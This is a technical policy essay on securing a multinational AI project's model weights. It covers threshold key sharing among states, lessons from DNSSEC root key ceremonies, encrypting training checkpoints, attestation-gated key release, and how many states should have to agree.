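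A rigged HSM could also leak its key through its normal output. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how cryptographers discovered this kind of leak while studying a Carter administration arms control proposal. The United States would have moved 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, and a Russian sensor in each silo would have signed a message reporting whether the silo held a missile. The Americans needed to be sure that the message contained nothing else, because ten extra bits would be enough to identify a silo. But many signature methods use a fresh random number for each signature, so a signing device can keep trying random numbers until the signature contains the ten bits it was built to leak.

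An HSM could leak a state's share in the same way. By trying about a thousand random numbers per operation, it could hide ten bits of the share in each output and leak a 256-bit share in 26 operations. A partial decryption has only one correct value, so it can't hide a message, but the proof attached to it contains a random number and could. Anderson's remedy for signatures is a method that uses no random number, such as RSA. But RSA would not resist quantum computers, so the states might instead have a second device, from a different maker, contribute to each random number and check that the HSM used the contribution.

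Simmons's general principle in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* is that the host and the monitor each contribute part of the system, and each has to trust only its own part. Unless all the parties collude, they can't produce a forgery that would go undetected. A 6-of-9 rule gives a weaker guarantee, because six compromised HSMs are enough to defeat it even if the other three are sound.

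The states can get close to the principle by buying from different makers. Every participant contributes to each share in distributed key generation, so a maker that can predict one HSM's random numbers does not know that state's share. If the same maker supplied all nine HSMs, it could predict every contribution and calculate the project key. The Chainflip theft showed how identical software can undo the benefit of separate owners. Nine makers may be unrealistic, but under a 6-of-9 rule no maker should supply more than five states, and no government should control makers that together supply more than five.

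### The internet's root key

A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which people create or use an important key in front of witnesses. The best documented series of ceremonies is for the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, the top of the directory. A single private key, the root key-signing key, signs the working keys that sign the root zone. VeriSign pointed out that whoever controls this key has the final say over what the root zone contains.

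Who should hold this key was a political question from the start. In October 2008 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on six models in NTIA's *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing* (2008). In one model, shown in the diagram *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, several organisations each hold a share of the key and pool enough shares to reconstitute it. VeriSign suggested that it store the HSM and give plastic keys to the twelve organisations that run the root servers, three of them based outside the United States. It said this would give it no special control, which would have been true only if its staff could not break into the HSM.

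ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, runs the eventual system through an affiliate called PTI. Individual volunteers hold the credentials, and none may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign.

| Role | Holders | What each holder keeps | Number who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer, Virginia site | 7 | Key to a deposit box at the site | 3 |
| Crypto officer, California site | 7 | Key to a deposit box at the site | 3 |
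| Recovery key share holder | 7 | Smart card with a share of the key that unlocks the backups | 5 |

The 21 current holders listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 17 countries, including Chile, China, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Crypto officers typically travel to one or two ceremonies a year. Recovery key share holders travel to a ceremony about once every five years to have their cards tested or updated, and otherwise only if a disaster destroys the working equipment. They must also prove every year that they still have their cards. In an emergency, IANA expects either group to reach a site for a ceremony held 48 to 72 hours after the announcement (*Trusted Community Representative Roles*).

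The officers' credentials never leave the sites. At a ceremony, each officer opens a deposit box and takes out the card that helps activate the HSM. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. The PIN therefore adds no protection, and security depends on the locked boxes, the guarded building and the witnesses.

Ceremonies usually take place four times a year. The HSMs are never connected to a network, according to *Signing the root in public* (2025), an officer's account on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. The public can check the February 2026 ceremony in California using the records in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026). These include the script with the participants' annotations, footage from three cameras, the machines' logs, the signing computer's complete operating system with its hash, and film of the acceptance test for new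 hardware. The operators destroy retired HSMs and publish certificates of destruction.

When IANA moves a new key between the sites, staff carry the encrypted copies in sealed, numbered bags, and IANA cannot use the key until every copy has arrived. If anyone loses track of a copy on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised. A joint AI project could apply the same rule whenever it moves an HSM or a backup of a share.

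Auditors examine the system every year, and IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. Small departures from the script are still common. A crypto officer wrote in an article for LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that a ceremony in April 2025 was the first in their two years of service to follow the script exactly. Participants record each departure, which helps outsiders tell a harmless mistake from an attempt to misuse the key.

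### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff found that a safe would not open. The officers could not use their credentials while the equipment was out of reach. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) attributed the failure to a faulty security mechanism and said the contents were not at risk. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith had to drill out the lock. On 15 February, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and the ceremony would start within hours.

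The pandemic disrupted the next ceremony, due in Virginia that April, because officers could not travel. Without a ceremony, the existing signatures would expire and DNSSEC checks would start to fail in July (Domain Incite, 2020). IANA's options included asking three officers to send in their deposit-box keys or drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model.

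In 2020, IANA moved the DNS root zone key-signing ceremony to California, close to its staff. Four representatives sent their deposit-box keys, and staff members stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Participants signed enough material for three quarters instead of one, so another ceremony wasn't needed until early 2021.

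This was a sensible way to keep the internet working, but for that ceremony the people who controlled the building also controlled a quorum. An officer watching from home could have reported misuse but not stopped it. The three-of-seven rule had always depended on the operator choosing not to drill the boxes.

With an HSM in each capital, the states would send messages instead of officials, so a closed border would not prevent a quorum. A host also could not get six shares by drilling open boxes in its own building. But each state would need a second HSM with a copy of its share, preferably at another site, in case a jammed safe made the first inaccessible.

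### The abandoned key and the changeover of October 2026

ICANN originally planned to replace the root key every three years. It first did so in October 2018, a year late, because confusing data had raised doubts about whether enough computers were ready. The pandemic then delayed the second replacement. The operators generated a new key in April 2023 but never put it into service. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that the key would have outlasted support for the HSMs that held it. The operators switched to HSMs from a different vendor and generated another key in April 2024.

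This would be harder for a joint AI project. The root's operators could discard an unused key and lose little, but a project key has to remain available for as long as the states want to open the checkpoints encrypted under it. That may be longer than any HSM maker supports a product. HSMs are designed to stop keys from leaving, and one maker's backup may not work in another maker's device. Resharing can avoid this problem because a new HSM receives a fresh share of the same project key without the old HSM exporting its share.

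The changeover took place on 11 October 2026. The operators had published the new key 21 months earlier so that computers could add it to their trusted keys. They had also signed material at earlier ceremonies for returning to the old key if problems arose. The Japanese domain registry's notice, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (JPRS, 2026), reports that ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone to plan. ICANN was still assessing reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) gives 22 March as the date for removing it from the root zone.

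One of the failures occurred in a home router. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, found that the latest official software for a one-year-old ASUS model trusted only the old key, so the router rejected correctly signed answers. The day after the change, Reddit's main site worked through the router, but its image servers did not. ASUS had released that software in August, more than a year and a half after the new key appeared.

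Chips that check deployment permits would need an update whenever a member state replaced its signing key. A chip that missed the update would reject valid new signatures from that state, and one that missed several might not recognize enough signatures to reach a quorum. A chip that still trusts an old key is a greater security risk, because it will accept signatures from a thief who has stolen that key. The project would need to publish new keys well in advance, have chips report which keys they trust, and set a firm date for revoking the old ones.

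### Limits of the comparison

People from many countries have run the root key's quorum for more than fifteen years, but they are not guarding the key for rival governments. Both sites are in the United States, and officers from some countries need an American visa to attend. The US government could therefore prevent a quorum by excluding enough officers, or it could seize the HSMs. Rivals sharing an AI project would have to assume that a host country might do either.

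Crypto officers also have a different job from governments that would hold shares of a project key. The officers witness the procedure and confirm that it followed the rules. They aren't expected to decide whether the root zone should be signed in a given quarter, and refusing would threaten a service that everyone uses. The governments would have to judge each request on its merits, and could legitimately refuse some.

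Misuse of a decryption key could also be harder to detect and reverse than misuse of a signing key. A forged DNS signature is useful only if it reaches somebody's computer, where it may leave evidence. ICANN can also replace a compromised root key, though with great disruption. A secret decryption of model weights might leave no such trace, and replacing the project key would not recover the copies. Public ceremonies therefore protect a decryption key less well than a signing key. Even if cameras show that participants followed the script in the room, six governments could still connect their HSMs somewhere else.

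The states could still borrow much of the procedure. They could invite one another's observers to watch each HSM being sealed and set up, and publish the script and the software's hash even if they kept the footage among themselves. They would also need to practise, because a project might go many months without opening a checkpoint, whereas the root's staff and officers use their key about four times a year. Regular rehearsals with a dummy file would reveal a failed HSM or a forgotten password before the states needed to open a real checkpoint.

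## Encrypting checkpoints and releasing their keys

A training run needs its keys far more often than releasing a finished model does, for which a key ceremony every few months might be enough. A large cluster saves dozens of checkpoints a day and has to reopen one whenever a failure stops the run. Dividing the key makes reopening a checkpoint much harder, though it hardly affects saving.

### Sealing a checkpoint

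The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A checkpoint that can resume training typically takes up 14 terabytes, because it also holds 12 bytes of optimizer data for each weight: a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that help set the size of its next adjustment, at four bytes each.

The cluster could seal a checkpoint as follows:

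1. Generate a random 256-bit data key for this checkpoint alone.
2. Divide the checkpoint into chunks and encrypt each one with the data key.
3. Encrypt the data key under the project's public key and store the result beside the chunks.
4. List the hashes of all the encrypted chunks in a file called a manifest, and sign it.
5. Erase the data key.

The cluster then cannot decrypt the file it has just written. It still holds the weights it is training in working memory, so the encryption protects only the stored copy.

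The signature matters because anyone can encrypt with a public key, so a saboteur could encrypt doctored weights and swap them in before a restart. The manifest should also record the training step, or the saboteur could pass off an old checkpoint as the latest one. The format OpenSSF (2025) describes already covers much of this, since one signature protects a list of hashes for the weights, configuration files and datasets.

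AES-GCM, a standard symmetric encryption method, can encrypt only about 64 GiB (69 gigabytes) in one piece, so the weights need at least 30 chunks and the full checkpoint at least 204. It encrypts a counter to produce a stream of random-looking bytes, then combines the stream with the file. The counter has 32 bits and advances every 16 bytes, so past 64 GiB it would start again and repeat the stream. Anyone could then combine two stretches of data encrypted with the same bytes to cancel out the stream and learn how the underlying weights differ.

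Each chunk also needs its own nonce, a number that gives it a different stream. The nonce need not be secret, so the chunk's position in the file can serve as the nonce if the data key is new. If a save fails halfway and the weights have since changed, the cluster must restart the save with a new data key to avoid repeating a stream.

Encryption would slow the cluster very little. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) encrypted about 300 MiB in 0.046 seconds, or nearly 7 gigabytes per second. At that speed, one server would need about five minutes to encrypt the weights and 34 minutes to encrypt the full checkpoint. A cluster of 2,048 machines would need about a second for the full checkpoint, because each machine would encrypt only about 7 gigabytes. The proof-of-concept software took more than three times as long to copy the data within memory as to encrypt it, but copying would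 still add only a few seconds.

CryptoTensors gives each matrix of weights its own key and encrypts those keys under a master key, so a machine can decrypt just the matrices it needs. A joint project could use the checkpoint's data key as the master key, so a quorum would still need to unlock only one key. But the format leaves the names and shapes of the matrices readable, which reveals much of the model's design. A project that wanted to hide the design from thieves would have to encrypt the names and shapes too.

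### Restarting a failed run

Saving a checkpoint requires only the public key, but every restart from sealed storage requires decryption. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or one about every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. (*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites a hardware failure every 2.78 hours from Meta's report, but that figure matches all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.)

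Larger clusters fail more often, and *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. At Meta's failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every half hour. Newer chips may be more reliable, but interruptions still take up training time. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that goodput (the share of time spent on useful training) was 77% over 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, with the whole job restarting from a checkpoint after a failure. Restarts are only one cause of lost time, so the goodput figure does not measure the failure rate.

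Restarting is slow even without a quorum. *FFTrainer* (2025) notes that setting up communication among 2,048 GPUs can take 1,000 seconds. Loading the checkpoint adds to this time, though the storage hardware may not be the bottleneck. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, found that restarts averaged only 21.5% of the storage system's maximum read speed.

*SPARe* also gives a formula, from earlier work by Saxena and colleagues, for how often to save so that the cluster is available for as much of the time as possible:

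T_c = T_s + √(T_s² + 2T_s(T_f + T_r))

T_c is the time between saves, T_s the time a save takes, T_f the time between failures and T_r the time a restart takes. Suppose a save takes one minute, a restart takes 20 minutes, and failures come every 186 minutes, as at Meta. The best time between saves is then about 21 minutes, which gives 68 checkpoints a day. A day's checkpoints would fill about 950 terabytes, so the cluster would soon delete most of them. With the symmetric fallback described earlier, the cluster would also have to deliver 612 secret shares a day to nine states, so that fallback is better kept for the few checkpoints the project archives.

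Under the same assumptions, the cluster would run about 90% of the time, ignoring the work it has to repeat after each failure. If every restart had to wait four hours for a quorum, it would run about 42% of the time. Governments would also have to respond about three times a day, including at night. They would soon automate their approval, which would defeat its purpose. The Binance theft showed what can happen when a system signs every request it receives.

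### A temporary key for restarts

The project could instead keep a temporary restart key in an HSM inside the cluster. The cluster would encrypt each data key twice, once under the project's public key and once under the restart key. After a failure, the HSM would quickly unlock the latest checkpoint. It would erase the restart key after, say, a week, and create a new one only if a quorum had signed a renewal. When training ended, the HSM would erase the last restart key, and only a quorum could then open the remaining checkpoints.

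This gives the host state an opportunity to break into the HSM, which is in its building. But while the run continues, the plaintext weights are in the same building, in the memory of thousands of accelerators. A host able to break into the HSM could probably also copy the weights from that memory, so requiring a quorum for every restart would add little protection. The project should keep the second encrypted copy of each data key inside the cluster and out of the archives that member states hold. Otherwise, someone who extracted a restart key could open that week's checkpoints anywhere.

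| Operation | Likely frequency | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a checkpoint | Dozens of times a day | The public key |
| Restarting in the same cluster | Several times a day | The restart key, which a quorum renews weekly |
| Opening an archived checkpoint | A few times a year | A full quorum |
| Exporting the weights to another site | Rarely | A full quorum |
| Deploying a finished model | Once per site or version | A full quorum and a signed permit |

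Weekly renewal would also let the members stop a run they no longer trusted, though not immediately, because the cluster could continue without a restart key until its next failure. If failures were independent and came about every three hours on average, the chance of a full day without one would be less than 1 in 2,000.

Newer training methods weaken this brake because they reduce the need to read from storage. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes training that, when a chip fails, drops that chip's group and continues with the rest. *Leto* (2026) recovers on the surviving hardware, using checkpoints held in other machines' memory. However, *LiveR* (2026) reports that most production systems still stop and relaunch the job when the number of machines changes. Members who want a dependable way to stop training should have the machines check for a current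 permit rather than wait for a failure.

### Releasing a key only to an approved machine

When a quorum approves an export or a deployment, it needs to know which machine will receive the data key. It can check this through attestation, a statement signed by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of processor features meant to keep a running program's data from the machine's operator. The program runs in a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, whose memory even the operating system cannot read.

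Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design in which a single key service checks the attestation and releases the data key. With a divided key, the states could each do the checking:

1. The operator starts the approved program in the protected area. The program contains no weights or keys.
2. Each state sends it a fresh random number.
3. The program creates a temporary key pair. The processor and the accelerators sign evidence that covers the software's hash, the random numbers and the temporary public key.
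4. Each state checks the evidence on its own equipment.
5. Each state that is satisfied calculates its partial decryption of the data key, encrypts the result with the temporary public key and sends it to the machine.
6. The program combines enough partial results to obtain the data key, checks the encrypted checkpoint against the manifest and decrypts it in protected memory.

The host can carry all of these messages but cannot read the partial decryptions. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists similar checks for a single key service, each of which blocks a different attack.

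| Evidence | What each state compares it with | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip certificate | The maker's public key and list of revoked certificates | Software pretending to be a chip |
| Random number | The number the state just sent | Replaying an old, valid response |
| Firmware and settings | The versions and settings it approved | Using a known flaw or turning off protection |
| Software hash | A program it has reviewed | Running a program that exports the weights |
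| Temporary public key | The key it uses to encrypt its reply | Passing the reply to another machine |

Dividing the checks removes a weakness of ordinary key services. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who took over the administrator's account at a cloud provider could find the encrypted weights, change the policy on the key and decrypt them. With nine separate services and a six-of-nine rule, the attacker would have to take over six. An IETF draft proposes that a broker handle attestation for companies, so that their existing systems can work unchanged. The states would do better to each run their own service, because a shared one might be more convenient but would bring the weakness back.

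A valid attestation doesn't settle whether a machine should receive the weights. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, treats this as a separate question of authorisation. Officials might take weeks to decide it, but the technical evidence has to be fresh, and the machine loses its temporary private key if it restarts. The states should therefore agree on the checkpoint, the software and the destination first, then arrange a short window in which their equipment checks the machine automatically. Each state could keep its HSM disconnected outside that window. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline until someone needs the weights.

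The software hash can also be falsely reassuring. Imran Siddique points out in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that a program with an approved export function still has that function after attestation. The states would have to read the source code and check that the running program matches it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Each state could then compile the source itself and compare hashes.

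This is manageable for a finished model, whose serving software need not change often, but it is harder for training software. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports that engineers keep changing the code during runs that last for months. Meta interrupted training at least once a day for maintenance such as firmware upgrades. If the states wanted attestation for every restart, they would have to approve new hashes constantly or hold up repairs. They might assign a small joint team to review changes during the run and reserve the slower national reviews for exports and deployments.

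A model of this size also runs on many machines. If nine states each checked 2,000 machines, they would perform 18,000 checks. They could instead check one machine whose approved program checks the others before passing on the data key. But if a flaw in that program made it accept a machine it should have rejected, that machine would receive the key.

### Existing designs

The closest published design is the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. It is for developers who install valuable models on customers' equipment. A manifest identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service both sign it. The service sends a single-use challenge, checks the response and encrypts the model key so that only the attested program can read it.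 That program must keep renewing its authorisation, and must stop serving the model and wipe the key if the authorisation lapses.

The joint signature prevents either party from writing the policy alone, which would suit a joint project. But the custodian still runs a single key service. Member states would have to replace it with nine services and threshold decryption, and all nine states, or at least a quorum, would have to sign the manifest.

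The specification had not reached version 1.0 when Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, described it that September. In Siddique's demonstration, which used synthetic evidence and loaded no model, the service released a placeholder key to an approved program and refused it to a modified one. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public test suite has 91 cases, which check the protocol's logic but skip cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. A more serious limit, Pogorelec notes, is that a signature made with a key stolen from a chip looks the same as a genuine one.

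In 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, built an earlier demonstration that came closer to the political problem. It was designed to let an owner lease out a model without letting the borrower copy it. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how the borrower starts an enclave with no model inside. The enclave attests to the owner's server, receives the model over an encrypted connection, and checks with the server before each query that the user has quota left. If the owner shuts the server down, the enclave rejects all further queries.

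The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) suggested that the United States could lease advanced models to allies in this way. The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small medical-imaging model, on an Intel processor without a GPU. The institute acknowledged that the demonstration was too slow and too exposed to certain hardware attacks to deploy as it stood. The design also let a single owner shut off access. In a joint project, a quorum could set the quota for a month at a time, so that no single member could cut off the others and nobody had to approve individual queries.

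Confidential computing for AI has since become a commercial product, but often to protect the customer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service that hides customers' data from both the Canadian AI company Cohere and the cloud provider. *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, a position paper by Addad, Blanchette and colleagues from the French defence supplier Thales, proposes exchanging models between countries as encrypted and signed packages. Most of the parts a joint project needs therefore exist separately. Engineers would still have to combine attestation with threshold decryption and test the result on a full-sized model.

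### Copies outside sealed storage

The scheme protects only the files that the cluster seals, but training produces many other copies, some of them to speed up recovery. *FFTrainer* describes restarts that put hundreds of gigabytes per GPU, including checkpoint data, on local disks or in memory. Copies in the memory of surviving machines, as in *Leto*, never pass through sealed storage. The project could encrypt each local disk with a key that exists only in that machine's memory, so that cutting the power makes the disk unreadable.

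Loading a sealed checkpoint creates copies too. When Zhu and colleagues decrypted a 300 MiB matrix, their software briefly used nearly 900 MiB because it held the data in several places at once. It also kept the decrypted matrix in memory for later use. An approved program would have to keep all these copies inside the protected area and overwrite them when it no longer needs them.

Later stages of training put copies of the weights in more places. Reflection used 10,500 GPUs over four weeks for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The machines that generate the attempts need regular copies of the latest weights. Engineers also make compressed versions that run on fewer chips. A four-bit version of a trillion-parameter model takes up about half a terabyte and may be almost as useful as the original. The conversion program writes a new file,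 which is unencrypted unless someone has configured the program to encrypt its output.

Debugging is another common way for weights to leak. When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory to disk, in a file called a dump, to help engineers find the cause. With several crashes a day, these dumps could contain large parts of the model. Confidential computing turns off many debugging tools for this reason, but engineers rely on them, especially when the source of a failure is unclear. Many failures at ByteDance did not clearly show which machine was at fault. The cluster could encrypt dumps under the restart key and let engineers read them only on approved machines.

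Plaintext copies made before the project sealed a model may also remain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying them once the encrypted version is ready, and warn that insecure backups can defeat the whole system. A nightly backup could copy an unsealed file that an engineer briefly left on a shared disk, and keep it for years.

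## Choosing how many states, and which, must agree

Under an m-of-n rule, any m holders can misuse the project key, and any n−m+1 can stop the others from using it. Holders who can stop the others form a blocking group. Raising m by one makes misuse harder and blocking easier, because the two numbers always add up to n+1. Under Forethought's six-of-nine rule, misuse takes six states and blocking takes four. (Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes that can block a k-of-n decision at n−k, which is one too low. If three of nine states refuse, the other six can still act.)

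### Theft and lockout with nine members

Suppose thieves have the same chance p of stealing each share, and success against one state does not affect their chances against another. The chance that they get exactly k of the n shares is C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k holders out of n. They need at least m shares, so the chance that they can decrypt is

P(theft) = the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k) for k from m to n

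A holder may also be unavailable when the project needs it, because its equipment has failed, an official has lost a password or its government is in crisis. If each holder has the same chance q of being unavailable, the chance of a lockout is

P(lockout) = the sum of C(n,k) × q^k × (1−q)^(n−k) for k from n−m+1 to n

With nine members and a 10% chance of each mishap, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Theft of a quorum | Lockout |
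|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | One in a billion | 61% |

With a single holder, the risks of theft and lockout would each be 10%, so five-of-nine is more than a hundred times safer on both counts. Raising the threshold from five to six reduces the risk of theft by 0.08 percentage points but increases the risk of lockout by nine times that amount, so it is worthwhile if theft would do more than nine times as much harm as lockout. Raising it from six to seven is worthwhile only if theft would do more than 729 times as much harm.

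Six is therefore the best threshold across a wide range of assumptions about how much worse theft is than a lockout, and the true figure probably falls within that range. A lockout often ends when someone repairs a machine or a government changes its mind, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights. But if four states permanently lose their shares, the project loses every checkpoint encrypted under the key.

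The 10% figures are illustrative and need a time period. If thieves had a 10% chance of stealing each share every year and the states never replaced the shares, each share would have a 41% chance of being stolen within five years. Thieves would then have an 11% chance of holding six, so a high threshold can't make up for leaving old shares in use.

Admitting new members changes the risks too. If three more states received shares and the threshold stayed at six, the risk of theft would rise about eightfold, to 0.05%. With a threshold of eight out of twelve, both risks would be lower than with six out of nine.

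### When several shares fail together

The formulas assume that mishaps are independent, but one flaw in a type of HSM can expose every share stored in HSMs of that type. Suppose there is a 1% chance that thieves find such a flaw, in addition to the 10% chance of stealing each share in some other way. If five states use that HSM, the flaw gives the thieves five shares, and they have a 34% chance of getting at least one of the other four. The risk that thieves get a quorum rises from 0.006% to 0.35%.

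If all nine states used that HSM, the risk would be at least 1% under any threshold, so even nine-of-nine, whose risk had seemed to be one in a billion, would be little safer than six-of-nine. If only three states used it, the risk would be about 0.02%. Limiting each HSM maker to five states stops one flaw from exposing a full quorum, but a limit of three is much safer.

Allies may also share contractors, secure networks and intelligence staff, and one powerful ally may pressure all the others. They tend to refuse together. If four allies always made the same decision, with a 10% chance of refusing, the risk of lockout would be about 10% instead of 0.8%.

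Before setting the threshold, the project could list each state's HSM maker, software, contractors and close allies, then work out how few separate failures would expose six shares. One failure was enough at Ronin, where attackers reached the quorum of five through a single company.

### Forethought's keys and votes

Five of Forethought's nine founding countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes, a long-standing intelligence-sharing alliance. Under a six-of-nine threshold, these five need only one more share to decrypt the weights. The other four, which are part of the semiconductor supply chain, can block decryption only if they all withhold their shares.

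The rule gives the United States no special position. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude it, so any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights against its wishes.

Votes, by contrast, are weighted by equity. The United States has 52% and the other eight founders have 15% combined. Countries in good standing receive 10%, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. A two-thirds majority is impossible without the United States, because everyone else together has only 48%. The nine founders together have 67%, just over two-thirds. If the eight smaller founders had equal stakes and one voted no, the other founders would have about 65% and would need votes from other shareholders.

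Forethought does not specify how to count unsold equity or equity held by companies, which have no vote. If only the founders' equity counted at first, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and could pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty. A separate requirement that six founders consent would prevent this, but the draft omits it.

With that requirement, every valid decision to release the weights has the support of enough key holders to carry it out, though six founders can still decrypt without a valid vote. The draft treaty also allows this, and it lets four founders who lose a vote block the release by withholding their shares.

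### Requiring a particular member

The treaty could define approval as the consent of the United States and any five other founders, and the keys could enforce the same rule. *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (Simmons, 1991) describes a close parallel, a treaty that requires the consent of the United States and at least two of its three allies. Simmons counted twenty different access rules for four parties, treating rules that differ only in which party has which role as the same. Only four of the twenty depend solely on how many parties agree.

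The states can require one member's participation by making the project key the sum of two numbers. The United States keeps one number, and the other eight founders share the second under a 5-of-8 rule. To decrypt, the United States calculates one part of the ElGamal mask and five of the other founders jointly calculate the second. Multiplying the two parts gives the whole mask, so nobody has to assemble the key. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, only the 56 that include the United States can decrypt.

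Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which the proposal is modelled, had a similar voting rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), fourteen kinds of important decision under the 1964 agreements needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the US had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5% of the votes, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

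A joint AI project could imitate the 60-day rule by giving a neutral secretariat a tenth share and leaving the threshold at six. After 60 days of deadlock, the secretariat would contribute its share, so five states would be enough. But the cryptography would not enforce the delay, and five states that bribed or hacked the secretariat could release the weights immediately.

An American veto would also remove one of the main benefits of dividing the key. If the United States seized the data centres on its territory, the other founders would still have encrypted copies at home but could never open them. They might accept a veto over ordinary decisions but insist on a way to act together without the United States after a serious breach.

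### Giving some states more shares

Extra shares can produce both versions of the American position, an absolute veto and one that the other founders can override. If the United States holds four shares, each of the other eight founders holds one, and decryption takes nine, the United States needs five partners, and the other eight can't decrypt without it because they have only eight shares. If the United States holds three shares and decryption takes eight, it still needs five partners, but the other eight can decrypt without it if they all agree.

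| Rule | Theft of a quorum | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Any six founders | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| The United States and five others | 0.004% | 10.5% |
| The United States and five others, or all eight others | 0.004% | 6.1% |

These figures again assume that each state has a 10% chance of each mishap. Lockouts increase greatly because an absolute veto makes the project depend on one government's equipment and goodwill. The United States could reduce the risk of an accidental lockout by keeping backups of its shares.

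In his original paper, Shamir suggested giving senior members extra shares. Tassa (2007), in *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, objects that extra shares cannot guarantee a senior member's involvement, because enough junior members can always reach the threshold without one. Eight founders with one share each cannot reach a nine-share threshold, but if the project admitted one more state and gave it a share, they could, and the American veto would disappear without a vote to abolish it. Splitting the key into a sum avoids this problem.

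Matching the equity exactly would require many more shares. If the eight smaller founders had equal stakes, the smallest exact division would have 800 shares, with 416 for the United States, 15 for each of the eight smaller founders, and 264 for later members and other countries. Decryption would require 534 shares. The American shares would total only about 13 kilobytes, but the United States would have to contribute 416 partial results or combine them into one first.

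This isn't always practical for large networks. Tonkikh and Freitas (2023), in *Swiper*, point out that software can easily add up unequal votes, but threshold cryptography needs whole numbers of shares. Their method replaces large voting powers with a few "tickets". For Aptos, a blockchain with 104 participants and about 847 million units of voting power, 27 tickets were enough to ensure that any group with less than a third of the power had less than half of the tickets. The drawback is that a group with 40% of the power might or might not have half of the tickets. In many cases, adding an ordinary weighted vote removes this uncertainty.

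*Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) uses a different construction, which limits how far one holder's power can exceed another's. It suggests splitting a holder with 33% of the power into three virtual holders with 11% each, so that most of the extra work falls on the largest holder. Nine governments do not need either shortcut. They would do better to choose a rule they can explain in one sentence, such as "the United States and five others", than to weight the key shares by equity.

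### Compartments and nested quorums

The smaller founders might worry more about the Five Eyes acting with a single outside partner than about an American veto. One remedy, based on Simmons's treaty example with two Russians and two Americans, is to give each group of countries its own quorum. The project key could be the sum of two numbers, one split 4-of-5 among the Five Eyes and the other split 2-of-4 among the remaining founders. Decryption would still take six states, but only 30 of the 84 possible groups of six would qualify.

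A less restrictive rule would require any six founders, including at least two from outside the Five Eyes. Tassa describes a simple way to combine such conditions by splitting the secret into random parts that add up to it and giving each part its own threshold. All nine founders would divide one part 6-of-9, and the four outside the alliance would also divide another part 2-of-4. This excludes only the four six-member groups made up of the Five Eyes and one outsider. Any three outsiders could then block a release, whereas under plain 6-of-9 they would need all four.

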